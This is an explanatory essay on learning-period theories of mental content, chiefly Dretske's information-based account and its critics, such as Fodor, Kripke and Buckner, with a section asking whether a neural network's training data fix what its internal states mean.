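# Learning-Period Accounts of Misrepresentation and Whether Training Data Fix Meaning

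## What an account of meaning must say about error

Philosophers disagree over what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses. According to learning-period accounts, a mental state means what it responded to while its owner was learning, and if something else sets it off later, that response is a mistake. The American philosopher Fred Dretske put forward the best-known account of this kind in 1981. Other philosophers, above all Jerry Fodor, criticized it heavily, and Dretske and others have since tried to repair its faults while keeping the idea. The idea may also apply to artificial intelligence, because AI models have their own learning period, training, before people use them. If learning can fix what a brain state means, then perhaps training data can fix what a model's state means, and therefore which of the model's odd responses are errors.

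A woman walking home at dusk looks over a hedge, sees a large dark shape and thinks there is a horse in the field. The shape is a cow. Her thought involved a brain state, presumably some set of neurons firing, of the same kind that occurs when she sees a horse in good light. Philosophers call such a state a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something. Its content is what it is about, presumably "horse" in this case, and determines when the representation applies correctly. The kind of state is a type, and each occurrence of it is a token. This type has had thousands of tokens in her life, most of them in front of horses, but this one occurred in front of a cow. It is a misrepresentation because its content does not fit the animal in the field.

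A theory that cannot explain why the content is "horse" has missed something central, since many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent would not be a representation at all. Smoke in a forest means fire, in one sense of "means", but smoke is never false, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Thoughts and sentences can be false. The meaning of sentences is easier to explain because people share conventions for using them, whereas nobody made a convention about the woman's neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the sign "%", which means percent because people have a shared arrangement to use it that way.

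### The simple causal account and the disjunction problem

An old idea is that a representation means what it resembles. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave two reasons for rejecting it. First, resemblance is symmetric, so Mao resembles his portrait just as it resembles him, but he does not represent it. Second, a thought about a particular tiger is about that tiger only, however many others look exactly like it. Causation does better on both counts, because effects do not in general cause their causes, and paw prints left by one tiger were not left by its double.

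Several philosophers, many of them at the University of Wisconsin, tried to explain content in terms of causes. On the simplest version, the simple causal account, a type of state means whatever causes its tokens. Horses cause the woman's state, so the state means "horse". Nobody defends the account in this form, but it is the natural starting point, and the way it fails has shaped later accounts.

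It fails because of the cow. Let R be the type of state in question.

1. On the simple causal account, R means whatever causes tokens of R.
2. Horses cause tokens of R. So far, R means "horse".
3. This evening a cow at dusk caused a token of R. We want to call that token false.
4. But a cow at dusk is now among the things that cause R, and by the first step the causes of R are what R means. Horses account for only some of R's tokens and cows at dusk for only some. "Horse or cow at dusk" covers them all.
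5. So R means "horse or cow at dusk".
6. The animal in the field is a cow at dusk. The token is true after all.

The same argument applies to any other mistake, such as one caused by a donkey in fog or a painted board. Fodor called the mistaken tokens "wild" and objected that on a causal account no token is ever wild. This is the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement joined by "or". Fodor also argued more generally that only a state of affairs that obtains can cause a token, so if the cause is also the token's truth condition, the token is true. A theory that equates truth conditions with causes will therefore assign them only to true tokens.

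Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, gives two replies to the objection that cows cause R too rarely or too unreliably to count. First, a cow does reliably cause R in the circumstances where one has just done so, if those are described in enough detail (this light, this hedge, this angle). Second, some mistakes are systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice is still wrong every time.

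An account of meaning also cannot simply ban contents with "or" in them, because some states do have broad contents. The *Causal Theories* entry considers someone who confuses foxes with dogs even in good light and at close range, and suggests that such a person may have no representation of dogs in particular, only one of the dog family. That seems right, or at least plausible. The account must therefore explain why the woman at the hedge has the narrow content and this person has the broad one.

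R also has unwanted causes other than lookalikes. A dose of LSD might set off R, and so might the question "What animal won the Derby?" When a horse causes a visual token of R, it does so through a pattern of light on the retina, in daylight as well as at dusk. A solution that excludes cows from R's meaning may still fail to exclude these retinal patterns.

### The naturalistic condition

An account of the woman's error about the cow must explain why her state is *supposed* to be for horses. With instruments, we can appeal to somebody's intentions. Fodor discusses a voltmeter with corroded terminals that reads zero. We know the reading means "no voltage", rather than "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know the voltmeter is for measuring voltage, and it is for that because somebody intended it to be. But an intention is already a state with content, so explaining content by intentions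 presupposes what we want to explain.

Most of the philosophers in this debate accept the naturalistic condition, which says that an account of content may not use notions that presuppose meaning. Fodor's formula for an acceptable theory is "R represents S" if and only if C, where the statement of C contains no words like "means", "refers", "believes" or "intends". The condition rules out appeals to what a teacher wants a pupil to learn or what the maker of a voltmeter intended, because wanting and intending presuppose meaning.

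One reason to accept so strict a rule is to avoid circularity. The philosopher Paul Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance through the effect that the speaker intends it to have on an audience. This may be a good theory of utterances, but it does not explain the content of the intention. The larger motive is that physics does not count aboutness among the basic properties and presumably will never need to. Fodor concluded in 1987, in a remark quoted in Cohen's *Information and Content*, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else". In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) asks for a little less than Fodor's formula suggests. He does not insist on a strict reduction, but he wants explanatory links between content and properties that are not themselves semantic, mental or normative. He also wants content to depend on the physical facts, so that no two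 situations could differ in content without differing physically.

Not everyone accepts the condition. Cohen mentions Paul Churchland, who would sooner give up on contentful states than on naturalism, and John McDowell, who makes the opposite choice. Boghossian (1991), in *Naturalizing Content*, agrees that anyone with naturalist convictions needs a theory of this sort, but argues that theories built on information will not supply it. Cummins worries that the condition is too easy to meet. One can point to an occasion on which a cat caused the right state, call whatever mechanism was at work "M", and define content by what M would do. This definition avoids the forbidden words but explains nothing, so meeting the condition is only a minimum requirement for a good theory.

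### Kripke's error objection

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke reached much the same difficulty from another side, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. His example was arithmetic. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 in every other case:

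x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

If the person meant quus, the right answer to the new question is 5. The suggestion is mad, as Kripke cheerfully agreed, but every sum the person has ever done fits quus exactly as well as it fits addition. The sceptic wants to know what fact about the person rules it out. (Any finite record of past use leaves rivals of this kind open, and a learning period is a finite record, which is where Fodor's objection from inputs that never occurred during learning gets its grip.)

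The natural reply is that the person *would have* answered 125 if anyone had asked. On the dispositional account of meaning, which develops this reply, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Among Kripke's objections were that our dispositions are finite while addition is not, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. The second matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a speaker, Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers "28" when asked for 19 + 19. Everybody would say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions fix her meaning, she means a different function, something like addition without carrying, and "28" is correct. A person's dispositions therefore cannot by themselves settle which answers are correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's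 Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's description of the relation between meaning and future use as "normative, not descriptive".

Philosophers disagree about the sense in which meaning is "normative". Some think that meaning places the speaker under real obligations, while others think that it only sorts uses into correct and incorrect. Nearly all accept the weaker claim, which is enough to raise the problem of explaining error.

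Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, made the connection to causal theories explicit. He argued that a causal theory is one kind of dispositional theory, on which my mental symbol "horse" means whatever property I am disposed to apply it to. On a dark enough night, I am disposed to apply it to a cow that looks enough like a horse. The theory therefore wrongly implies that the symbol means "horse or cow", and it makes error impossible by definition, since any application I am disposed to make counts as correct. The disjunction problem and Kripke's error objection are essentially the same problem. Kripke's sceptic infers from it that there is no fact about what anyone means, while Fodor thought that some causal theory was still the best hope and wanted a better one.

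### Selecting the causes that count

Boghossian also held that a better account must pick out only some of a person's dispositions to use "horse", namely those with a property, which he called M, that belongs to all and only the dispositions to apply the symbol correctly. It must also be possible to say what M is without mentioning meaning. If there is such a property, the dispositions that have it fix the content, and the rest can be dispositions to err.

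Causal theories can make the same move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a family of theories, which Fodor labelled "type 1", that pick out situations in which only the right things can cause a state. The state's content is whatever causes it in those situations. Causes in other situations don't affect the content, so when something else causes the state there, the state can be false.

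The account then depends on how it picks out the privileged situations. Most people first think of good viewing conditions, so that R means whatever causes it in decent light, at a sensible distance, with nothing in the way. Cohen shows that which conditions are good depends on what R is about, which is what the account was supposed to explain. A microscope, for example, helps someone tell whether a paramecium is present but would stop them from telling whether there is an aardvark in the room.

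On a learning-period account, a mental state's meaning is fixed by the situations in which it was acquired. If a woman learned to recognise horses as a child by seeing them in daylight, then the state she acquired means "horse", and a cow that triggers it thirty years later doesn't change that meaning. Part of the account's appeal is that it seems we could establish from her history when she was learning, without first knowing what she means by anything. Whether we can depends on the details of Dretske's proposal that learning fixes what a representation means.

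In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman accepts the arguments against theories that select one privileged set of dispositions, and he cites Dretske's 1981 book as an example of such a theory. On his own view, all of a speaker's dispositions contribute to meaning, and a mistake is a use that conflicts with more firmly entrenched uses. Someone who calls a badly lit raccoon a "cat" would call it a "raccoon" from closer up, and the second disposition outweighs the first. This handles the woman at the hedge rather well, since she too would change her mind at the gate. But it requires a speaker with many other opinions that the mistaken one can conflict with. It also starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and Jackman allows that on some versions holding a sentence true is already a state with content. Those versions don't meet the naturalistic condition.

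### Training a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture or text as a list of numbers, combines these with its weights through a series of layers, and produces an output. The intermediate values are its activations. A pattern of activations that recurs across many inputs is the counterpart of a type of brain state, and its occurrence on one input is a token.

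Suppose engineers want a network to tell horses from cows. They collect photographs and label each one "horse" or "cow". Before training, the network's weights are more or less random, and so are its outputs. The engineers run a photograph through the network and compare the output with the label. A formula turns the gap between the two into a number, the loss, which is large when the output is badly off. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. The engineers repeat this with a great many photographs until the loss is low. Then they usually stop changing the weights and let people use the network.

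The training signal is whatever scores the outputs and drives the changes. For the horse network, it is the loss computed from the labels. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, trains mostly on ordinary text with no labels added. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the loss is high if it gave a low probability to the fragment that actually follows. Later stages often use a reward, a score for a whole answer, which may come from human raters or a program.

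The training distribution is the range of inputs that a model is trained on, together with how often each sort occurs. For the horse network, it might consist mostly of horses on grass at midday, with some cows in barns and very few photographs taken after sunset. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs the model receives in use. Those inputs may be of a sort that never occurred in training, or they may be the same sorts in different proportions. Which responses count as errors may depend on the kind of shift.

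A user gives the network a photograph of a cow in a field at dusk, and the network outputs "horse". The engineers would count this as an error because they would have labelled the picture "cow". But their standard comes from what they want, and under the naturalistic condition, their wishes cannot settle what the activations inside the network are about. The pattern behind the output might mean "horse", but it might equally mean "horse or cow at dusk" or "large animal on grass", either of which would apply correctly to the picture. In the training photographs, horses and large animals on grass nearly always appeared together, so a network that responded to either would have finished training with almost the same loss.

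## Dretske's proposal that learning fixes what a representation means

Dretske set out his account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, quotes Dretske's description of his task as baking "a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". Dretske first defined information without mentioning minds, so that brains, fingerprints and fuel gauges could all carry it. He then argued that learning can turn a state that merely carries information into one that has content and can therefore be wrong.

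### What it takes to carry information

In the 1940s, Claude Shannon developed a mathematical theory of communication that measures amounts of information. A throw of a die, for example, reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, which generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. Engineers mostly want averages over all the signals a channel might transmit, but Dretske wanted to know what information one particular signal carries. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) remarks that there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

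He did keep one idea from the engineers, which is that a signal carries information about something only if it depends on that thing in a lawful way. A ringing telephone carries the information that somebody has dialled its number. It carries no information about a phone in another house that happens to ring at the same moment, however often the coincidence occurs. The definition is this. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

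P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is an object, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the definition excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived.

The information a signal carries can depend on what the receiver already knows. Suppose a chess player learns that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the knight could only be on that square or one other, the same signal carries the information that it is on the other square. Knowledge is itself a state with content, so including it in the definition, as k, may seem to breach the naturalistic condition. Dretske answers that the receiver got this knowledge from earlier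 signals, and that the definition applies to those signals in turn, until there is no prior knowledge left to mention.

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. One was that he found it unacceptable for a signal to carry the information that an animal is a horse and that it is brown, but not that it is a brown horse. A threshold of 0.9 would allow this, because a signal could make it 0.91 probable that the animal is a horse and 0.91 probable that it is brown, but only 0.83 probable that it is a brown horse.

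The second reason is Dretske's xerox principle, which holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He chose the name because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, each link in the chain could have a probability of 0.91 while the probability of A given C fell to about 0.83. C would then fail to carry the information that A, even though both links met the threshold.

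The third reason is that information is supposed to be able to give knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, knowing the proportions is not enough to know that a ball drawn from it is red. Raising the proportion does not help, because someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery of a million cannot know that it will lose. Any probability threshold below 1 would therefore be arbitrary, and would count as information some things that do not give knowledge.

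One worry is that no real signal ever gives a probability of 1. The spring in a voltmeter might weaken, or a prankster might be interfering with the needle. Dretske replied that we work out such probabilities against a background that we treat as fixed, which he called the channel conditions, and give possibilities outside it a probability of zero, just as we ignore air molecules when we call a refrigerator empty. He admitted that what we treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, but argued that our ordinary notion of knowledge has the same feature. That seems a better defence of his theory of knowledge than of his theory of content. If the background depends on which possibilities people find worth considering, then his theory of content relies on a mental notion at a basic level, although it was supposed to avoid such notions.

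Information in this sense can never be false. If the probability that s is F is 1 given the signal, then s is F. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. So, like the smoke that means fire, information can't by itself explain the mistake of the woman at the hedge. Her state R carried no information that there was a horse in the field, because cows at dusk set it off too.

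The disjunction problem thus recurs in terms of probability. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, considers someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. The state we want to call this person's "cow" state carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present, because only the disjunction has a probability of 1 given the state. Dretske needed a further fact to pick out the narrower content.

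### Nesting and digital coding

A signal also carries much more information than its meaning includes. A sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing normally also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. Dretske says this further information is nested in the first, either by logic (squares are rectangles) or by natural law (bells ring when buttons close circuits). When Herman says that he won't come to the party, his utterance may carry the information that he speaks English, but it doesn't mean that he speaks English.

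Dretske used the words "digital" and "analog" in an unusual sense to single out one piece of information. In the chapter "Sensation and Perception", Dretske (1981) explains that a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. Otherwise, it carries that information in analog form. The statement "The cup has coffee in it" carries its information digitally. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it cannot show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and what shape the cup is.

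Dretske's example is a speedometer connected to a device that helps a learner driver change gear. The car can travel at any whole number of miles per hour from 0 to 99, and the device sounds one of four tones, for the ranges 0–14, 15–24, 25–49 and 50–99. At 43 mph, the pointer carries the exact speed, which is about 6.6 bits of information if all hundred speeds are equally likely. The third tone carries only the information that the speed is between 25 and 49, which is 2 bits. The device classifies the speed by discarding information, so 32 mph and 43 mph produce the same tone. Dretske thought all recognition works this way. To recognise the letter A, a program has to discard the typeface, size and tilt of each particular A.

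On this account, a state's content is the information it carries in digital form. A state has the content that s is F if it carries that information and no other information in which it is nested. Slater describes this content as the outermost shell of the state's information. The third tone, for example, carries the information that the car is doing less than 50 mph, but this is nested in the information that the speed is between 25 and 49 mph, so only the latter is a candidate for the tone's content.

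The definition runs into trouble when two properties always go together as a matter of law or necessity, because each piece of information is then nested in the other. Cohen points out that on a literal reading neither piece can be the content. If the definition counted only nesting that runs in one direction, the state would have both contents. Dretske accepted that a simple state can't have the first content without the second. For complex states, Slater reports, he looked at their parts. The belief that something is H₂O contains the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, which the belief that it is water lacks, so a person can have one belief without the other.

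A related difficulty is that horses cause the woman's visual state R only through patterns of light on her retina. A grazing horse, a galloping horse and a horse's head over a gate produce very different patterns, and Dretske suggests that such inputs may have nothing in common except the information they carry. R therefore carries no information about which pattern occurred, but it does carry the information that one of a very long list of patterns did. The definition in terms of digital coding avoids this difficulty by comparing only pieces of information about the same object, so something else must determine that the object is the horse and not the woman's own eye.

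### How a child learns what a bird is

If a state's content is simply the information it carries, the state cannot be false. Dretske therefore proposed that the content of a type of state depends on the information its tokens carried while the type was developing. His example is a child learning what a bird is.

1. Before learning, the child can already see birds. Her experience carries the information that the thing in front of her is a bird, but in analog form, mixed up with its colour, posture and distance.
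2. A teacher shows her birds and things that are not birds, and gives her some suitable feedback on what she says about them.
3. Over many trials a type of internal state develops, which we can call B. It comes to respond to birds of various colours and shapes, and to ignore the differences between them.
4. In time the child can pick out birds and tell them from other animals. Tokens of B now carry the information that something is a bird, in digital form, and B controls what she says and does about birds. The type has acquired the content "bird".
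5. Later she sees an airplane and says "bird". The airplane has set off a token of B. This token does not carry the information that the thing is a bird, because it isn't one. But it is a token of a type that developed to carry that information, and so it represents the airplane as a bird. She has a false belief.

Dretske illustrates the first step with a girl who cannot yet identify daffodils. She may have sharper eyes than her short-sighted teacher and be getting more information from the flowers, so a magnifying glass wouldn't help her. She needs to change how she codes the information she already receives, so that the fact that this is a daffodil can govern a single response. The speedometer device cannot make this kind of change, because it receives the exact speed but has no way of giving itself a new tone for speeds between 30 and 35.

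The control over behaviour in the fourth step is also a requirement. Slater notes that on the 1981 account, the experience of seeing a truck go by has a content but is not a belief, because that content does not govern what the person does. Control over behaviour became much more important in Dretske's 1986 and 1988 revisions of the theory. In the *Précis*, Dretske says that how the child acquires the ability at all is, as far as he is concerned, "a miracle". The theory takes successful learning for granted and uses it to explain meaning. This is reasonable in a theory of content, but it means that the theory is only as clear as our idea of what successful learning is.

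Dretske's proposal requires the airplane token to have the same content as the tokens that birds produced. To make this plausible, he compared the child's state to the blue ink on a map. A patch of blue means that there is water at a certain place. If a careless mapmaker prints blue where there is only a field, the patch still means water, and the map is wrong. Blue ink as a type has the function of carrying information about water, and each patch gets its meaning from the type, even if that patch fails to carry the information. In the same way, the child's token of B means "bird" because of its type, which got its meaning earlier.

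The comparison works well for the relation between type and token, but it leaves open how the type gets its role. Mapmakers give blue ink its role by convention, and could have chosen green. Nobody assigns roles to neural states, so Dretske proposed that they acquire them through learning. A mapmaker can write "blue = water" in the legend before printing a single accurate map. On Dretske's theory, however, a child can acquire a state with the content "bird" only if tokens of that state have first carried the information that something was a bird. Dretske (1983) also argued in *The epistemology of belief* that a creature can believe that something is Q, at least where Q is a simple concept learned from examples, only if it is the kind of creature that could know that something is Q. A creature can therefore falsely believe that something is a bird only if it is the kind that could know that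 something is a bird.

### Why the learning situation has to be a good one

Dretske explains knowledge with the example of Jimmy, who has a twin brother, Johnny. If the person coming through the door might well be Johnny, nobody can see that it is Jimmy, even if it is, because the light reaching the eye fits both twins. The example also applies to learning. If a child learned "horse" entirely from large shapes seen over hedges at dusk, in a district full of cows, the signals would carry only the information that a horse or a cow was there. The child's state could not then develop to carry anything narrower.

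Teachers and parents normally avoid this by pointing to a typical animal that is close by and in plain view. In a passage that Fodor treats as crucial, Dretske wrote that learners receive signals with "an intensity, a strength, sufficient unto delivering the required piece of information". The child needs good signals only while developing a state that is selectively sensitive to horses. After that, a poor signal, such as a glimpse of a cow in bad light, can trigger the state, but the state keeps the content it acquired from the good signals.

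On Dretske's proposal, the probability of a horse, given state R, was 1 under the conditions in which the woman at the hedge learned. R therefore came to mean "horse", so the token caused by the cow was false. Critics doubt that anyone's learning is so free of error or that it stops at a particular time, but if learning meets both conditions, the theory gives the result we want.

On Dretske's theory, a teacher's intention that a child learn about birds explains only why the child met so many clear examples of them. The intention is not part of what makes B mean "bird". If the child happened to get the same examples and feedback without a teacher, her state would develop in the same way and have the same content.

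The theory covers simple concepts that people learn from examples, but it is less convincing elsewhere. Cohen passes on a case from the philosopher Barry Loewer in which a child learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Every token during learning carries information about pictures of aardvarks, yet the child surely learns a word for the animal. Fodor and Cohen also object that a theory built on learning cannot explain how an innate state could be false. Dretske offered some reply in the book. According to Slater, he asked what information natural selection had designed an innate concept to carry, so that evolution fixes its content as learning does in other cases. This reply gives up the idea that learning is the only source of content but keeps the principle that content comes from a state's origin.

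### Water, oxygen and rust

Even good signals carry nested information, which is information that follows from the fact they signal. A child learning the word "water" sees water in glasses and baths, and her teacher approves when she says the word. By natural law all water contains oxygen, so every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Dretske's account therefore has to explain why the child's internal state does not acquire the content "contains oxygen".

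The definition of digital coding gives part of the answer, since the information about oxygen is nested in the information about water. But it leaves open why the child's state carries the more specific information, which it would not do if she had become sensitive to oxygen in general. Dretske says this is easy to check by showing her things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust or air, and seeing whether she calls them "water". She won't, which shows that she had not learned to respond to oxygen, even though it was present in every sample.

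The test relies on the principle that information in a signal causes an effect only if the properties carrying that information cause the effect. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. The pattern of the knocks, not their loudness, carries the information that your friend has arrived. If the pattern makes you believe that your friend is there, the information caused your belief. The same knocks may frighten away a fly, but any knocks that loud would have done so, so the information did not cause the fly to leave. Likewise, what the child is responding to depends on which properties of the signals cause her response. These are the properties that carry the information that something is water "or some approximation thereto", as Dretske puts it, since a child's concept may need refining for years.

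In *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske describes a test of this kind by Heinrich Klüver, who trained monkeys to respond to the larger of two rectangles. Responding to a rectangle of one particular size would have earned the same rewards in training. But when Klüver changed the sizes, the monkeys still chose the larger rectangle, so they had become sensitive to the relation between the two. Chimpanzees can also learn to choose the middle-sized of three rectangles, but monkeys find this extremely difficult. Dretske supposes for the sake of argument that monkeys can't do it at all. Their experience would still carry the information about which rectangle is middle-sized, because they can see that it is smaller than one and larger than the other. But they could not extract this information and act on it, so they would have no concept of being intermediate in size.

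Tests with rust or new rectangles can distinguish properties only if one can occur without the other. They cannot separate being water from being H₂O, because no one can offer the child a sample of one without the other. The tests also have a consequence that Dretske may not have wanted. If the child's reaction to rust is evidence of what her state means, even though she saw no rust during the lessons, then what it means depends partly on how she *would* have responded to things she was never shown. Fodor's main objection starts from this dependence, because a child who calls an airplane a "bird" after her training would presumably have done the same during it.

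### What the account gains

Unlike the simple causal account, Dretske's makes a state's meaning depend only on what it carried information about as it developed, so the state can misrepresent its later causes. The account allows for systematic mistakes as easily as occasional ones. If the woman mistook every cow she saw at dusk for a horse for the rest of her life, R would still mean "horse", because later tokens can't change how R developed.

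Another advantage is that learning is something that happened, whereas good viewing conditions are an ideal. Cohen has a second objection to relying on them, besides the one about the microscope. In the best of light, somebody who believes that aardvarks are too small to see will not think "aardvark" when one walks in. A theory of ideal conditions must therefore exclude beliefs of this sort, and in doing so it mentions the contents of other mental states, which the naturalistic condition forbids. Dretske could point to the lessons a child actually had. Whatever else she believed at the time, either a state developed that was sensitive to aardvarks or it did not. (He still owed a description of learning that doesn't define it as the period in which a state gets its content.)

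On Dretske's account, content can also vary from one person to another, as it seems to in life. The person who confuses foxes with dogs never developed a state sensitive to dogs in particular, so that person's state applies correctly to a fox. A neighbour who learned to tell the two apart has a state that means "dog", so the neighbour makes a mistake when a fox in the headlights sets it off, even if both people use the same word for the fox.

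On Dretske's account, what a state means can depend on things the learner never encountered. Fodor reports Dretske's treatment of an imaginary planet with two liquids, H₂O and XYZ, that people there cannot tell apart. Someone on that planet learns "water" from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske held that this person's state means "H₂O or XYZ", because H₂O would have triggered the state just as well, even though none was present at the lessons. If the planet had contained no H₂O, the same lessons would presumably have produced a state that meant XYZ alone.

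## Later accounts that tie content to learning

On Dretske's 1981 account, a state comes to mean "bird" only if nothing but birds sets it off while it develops. Dretske saw that this made error hard to explain realistically, and he replaced the account with one based on functions that states acquire through learning. Jesse Prinz and Cameron Buckner later tied content to learning too. Prinz based a concept's content on the first thing that caused the concept, while Buckner based it on corrections that the learner has yet to make. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) also raises a dilemma for accounts that base content on the past, and this dilemma is a good test of all three philosophers' accounts.

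### Perfect and imperfect indication

In his later work, Dretske wrote mostly about what a state "indicates". A state indicates a condition if the two reliably occur together, as a wide ring in a tree trunk goes with a year of vigorous growth. It is less clear how reliably they must occur together. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, took Dretske to mean a strong correlation. Stich (1990), discussing the same book by Dretske in *Building Belief*, took him to mean that the indicator occurs only when the condition does. Buckner's dilemma depends on this ambiguity.

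His example is a bird with an internal state that makes it snap at things. While the bird is learning, the state correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small, dark, moving specks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the state occurs 100 times during learning, always when a speck is present. Ninety of the specks are prey, eighty of those are flies, and seventy of the flies are houseflies. The other ten specks are drifting seeds. Given the state, the probability is then 1 for a speck, 0.9 for prey, 0.8 for a fly and 0.7 for a housefly.

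If indication has to be perfect, the state indicates specks and nothing else on this list. That is a definite answer, but it makes the bird right about the seeds. For the state to mean "prey", the bird would have to learn somewhere without seeds or other decoys, and it could then make mistakes only in a different environment. Buckner objects that hardly any creature learns in such conditions. Learners make mistakes in training, they settle for a state that is right often enough to be worth having, and the signals they receive are noisy and sometimes deceptive. (He adds that people go on improving for decades, so learning may have no clear end.)

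If indication may be imperfect, the seeds are no longer a problem, but the state now indicates too much. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, it indicates specks, prey and flies. Reinforcement, the strengthening of behaviour by reward, does not single one out, because it depends only on how well each condition correlates with the reward, and all three do to some extent. Picking the best correlation would give different answers depending on whether we used the bird's *state*, which correlates best with specks, or the *reward*, which correlates best with prey.

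Buckner grants that perfect indication at least gives a definite content, but Stich's butterfly example is a reason to doubt even that. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but don't store the foul-tasting substance. The state that makes a bird keep away indicates monarchs where only monarchs live, but where both species are common it indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. Stich imagines a region where both species live at one end, only monarchs live at the other, and viceroys gradually become rarer in between. There seems to be no principled point at which the content changes, so for a bird in the middle nothing settles whether avoiding a very rare viceroy is a mistake. Dretske could say that viceroys are too rare there to count, but that would again make content depend on which possibilities people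 choose to ignore.

### Functions and the argument from conditioning

A fuel gauge is wrong if it reads "full" when the tank is full of water, because its function is to show how much fuel is left. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, called anything with this kind of function a representational system. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), he used functions to explain error. On his account, a state means what it has the function of indicating, and it keeps that function even when it fails to perform it.

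It is hard to say which function a natural state has. Dretske's example, which Cummins discusses in the chapter after *Covariance II*, is a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes down towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that follows the field north swims down, away from surface water with enough oxygen to kill it. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed, and one moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its magnets have misrepresented the location of oxygen-free water if their function is to indicate that location, but they have made no error if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. It seems we could explain away any error like this by choosing something nearer to the organism as what the state is supposed to indicate.

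Dretske accepted that nothing in so simple a creature rules out the nearer candidate, the direction of the magnetic field, and he asked what would. Suppose that the bacterium also had a temperature sensor, and that a change in either detector could set off an inner state R, which changes the direction of swimming. Deep water is cold as well as low in oxygen, so both detectors would help the bacterium find it. Because either detector could set off R, R would indicate neither the direction of the field nor a change in temperature, but it would still indicate oxygen-free water.

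R might, however, mean "the magnets have turned or the temperature has changed". Dretske appealed to learning to exclude this content. If the creature can undergo conditioning, a new stimulus can come to trigger R as an old one did, so there is no fixed list of stimuli for R to represent. Different stimuli will trigger R at different times in the creature's life, but all of them will be signs of the same distant condition. So if R has what Dretske called a "time-invariant function", it must be to indicate that condition. Dretske thought that R's function stays the same, rather than changing each time a stimulus joins the list, because R keeps serving the same need and serves it better as the creature learns.

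The argument rules out the retinal patterns that come between a horse and the woman at the hedge. She can learn to recognise horses by their hoofbeats or by a photograph of an ear, so no list of patterns stays fixed long enough to be what her state R is about. But the argument doesn't show that R is about horses rather than horses or cows. Cummins makes this point with mice and shrews. If both set off a state, both are distant conditions, and conditioning gives no reason to choose one of them over the pair. He also objects that the argument doesn't rely on functions. It rules out the nearer contents because R would not vary with them even in optimal conditions, and Dretske has again not said which conditions are optimal.

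### Recruitment

Dretske gave learning a larger part in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he wanted to show that what a state means can help explain what its owner does. His 1984 paper describes a picture of a black horse that covers a hole in the wall. A picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well, so the picture's content makes no difference to what it does there. The same could be true of an internal state's content.

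Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause to explain how content could matter. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines a triggering cause as an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever made the triggering cause have that effect. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose garage door opens by itself on a warm day. The heat, which is the triggering cause, bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is the history that explains why the thermostat controls a garage door and not a furnace. The friend may have wired it that way to cool the house, or as a joke.

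Dretske applied the distinction to conditioning. A rat is in a box with a lever that delivers food only when a light is on. From the beginning the rat has an internal state C that indicates the light, but C has no effect on what its paws do. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. As this is repeated, C gradually gains control over the pressing, until the light triggers C and C triggers the movement. C has this control only because it indicates the light. A state that indicated something unrelated to the food would not have gained it.

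Dretske called this process recruitment. Once learning has recruited C because C indicates a condition F, he wrote, C "acquires, thereby, the function of indicating F". If a reflection later sets off C while the light is off, C still has its function but fails to perform it, so the rat misrepresents the light as being on. Similarly, an engineer builds a metal strip into a thermostat because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. But nobody has to intend the rat's C to indicate anything, so the account respects the naturalistic condition.

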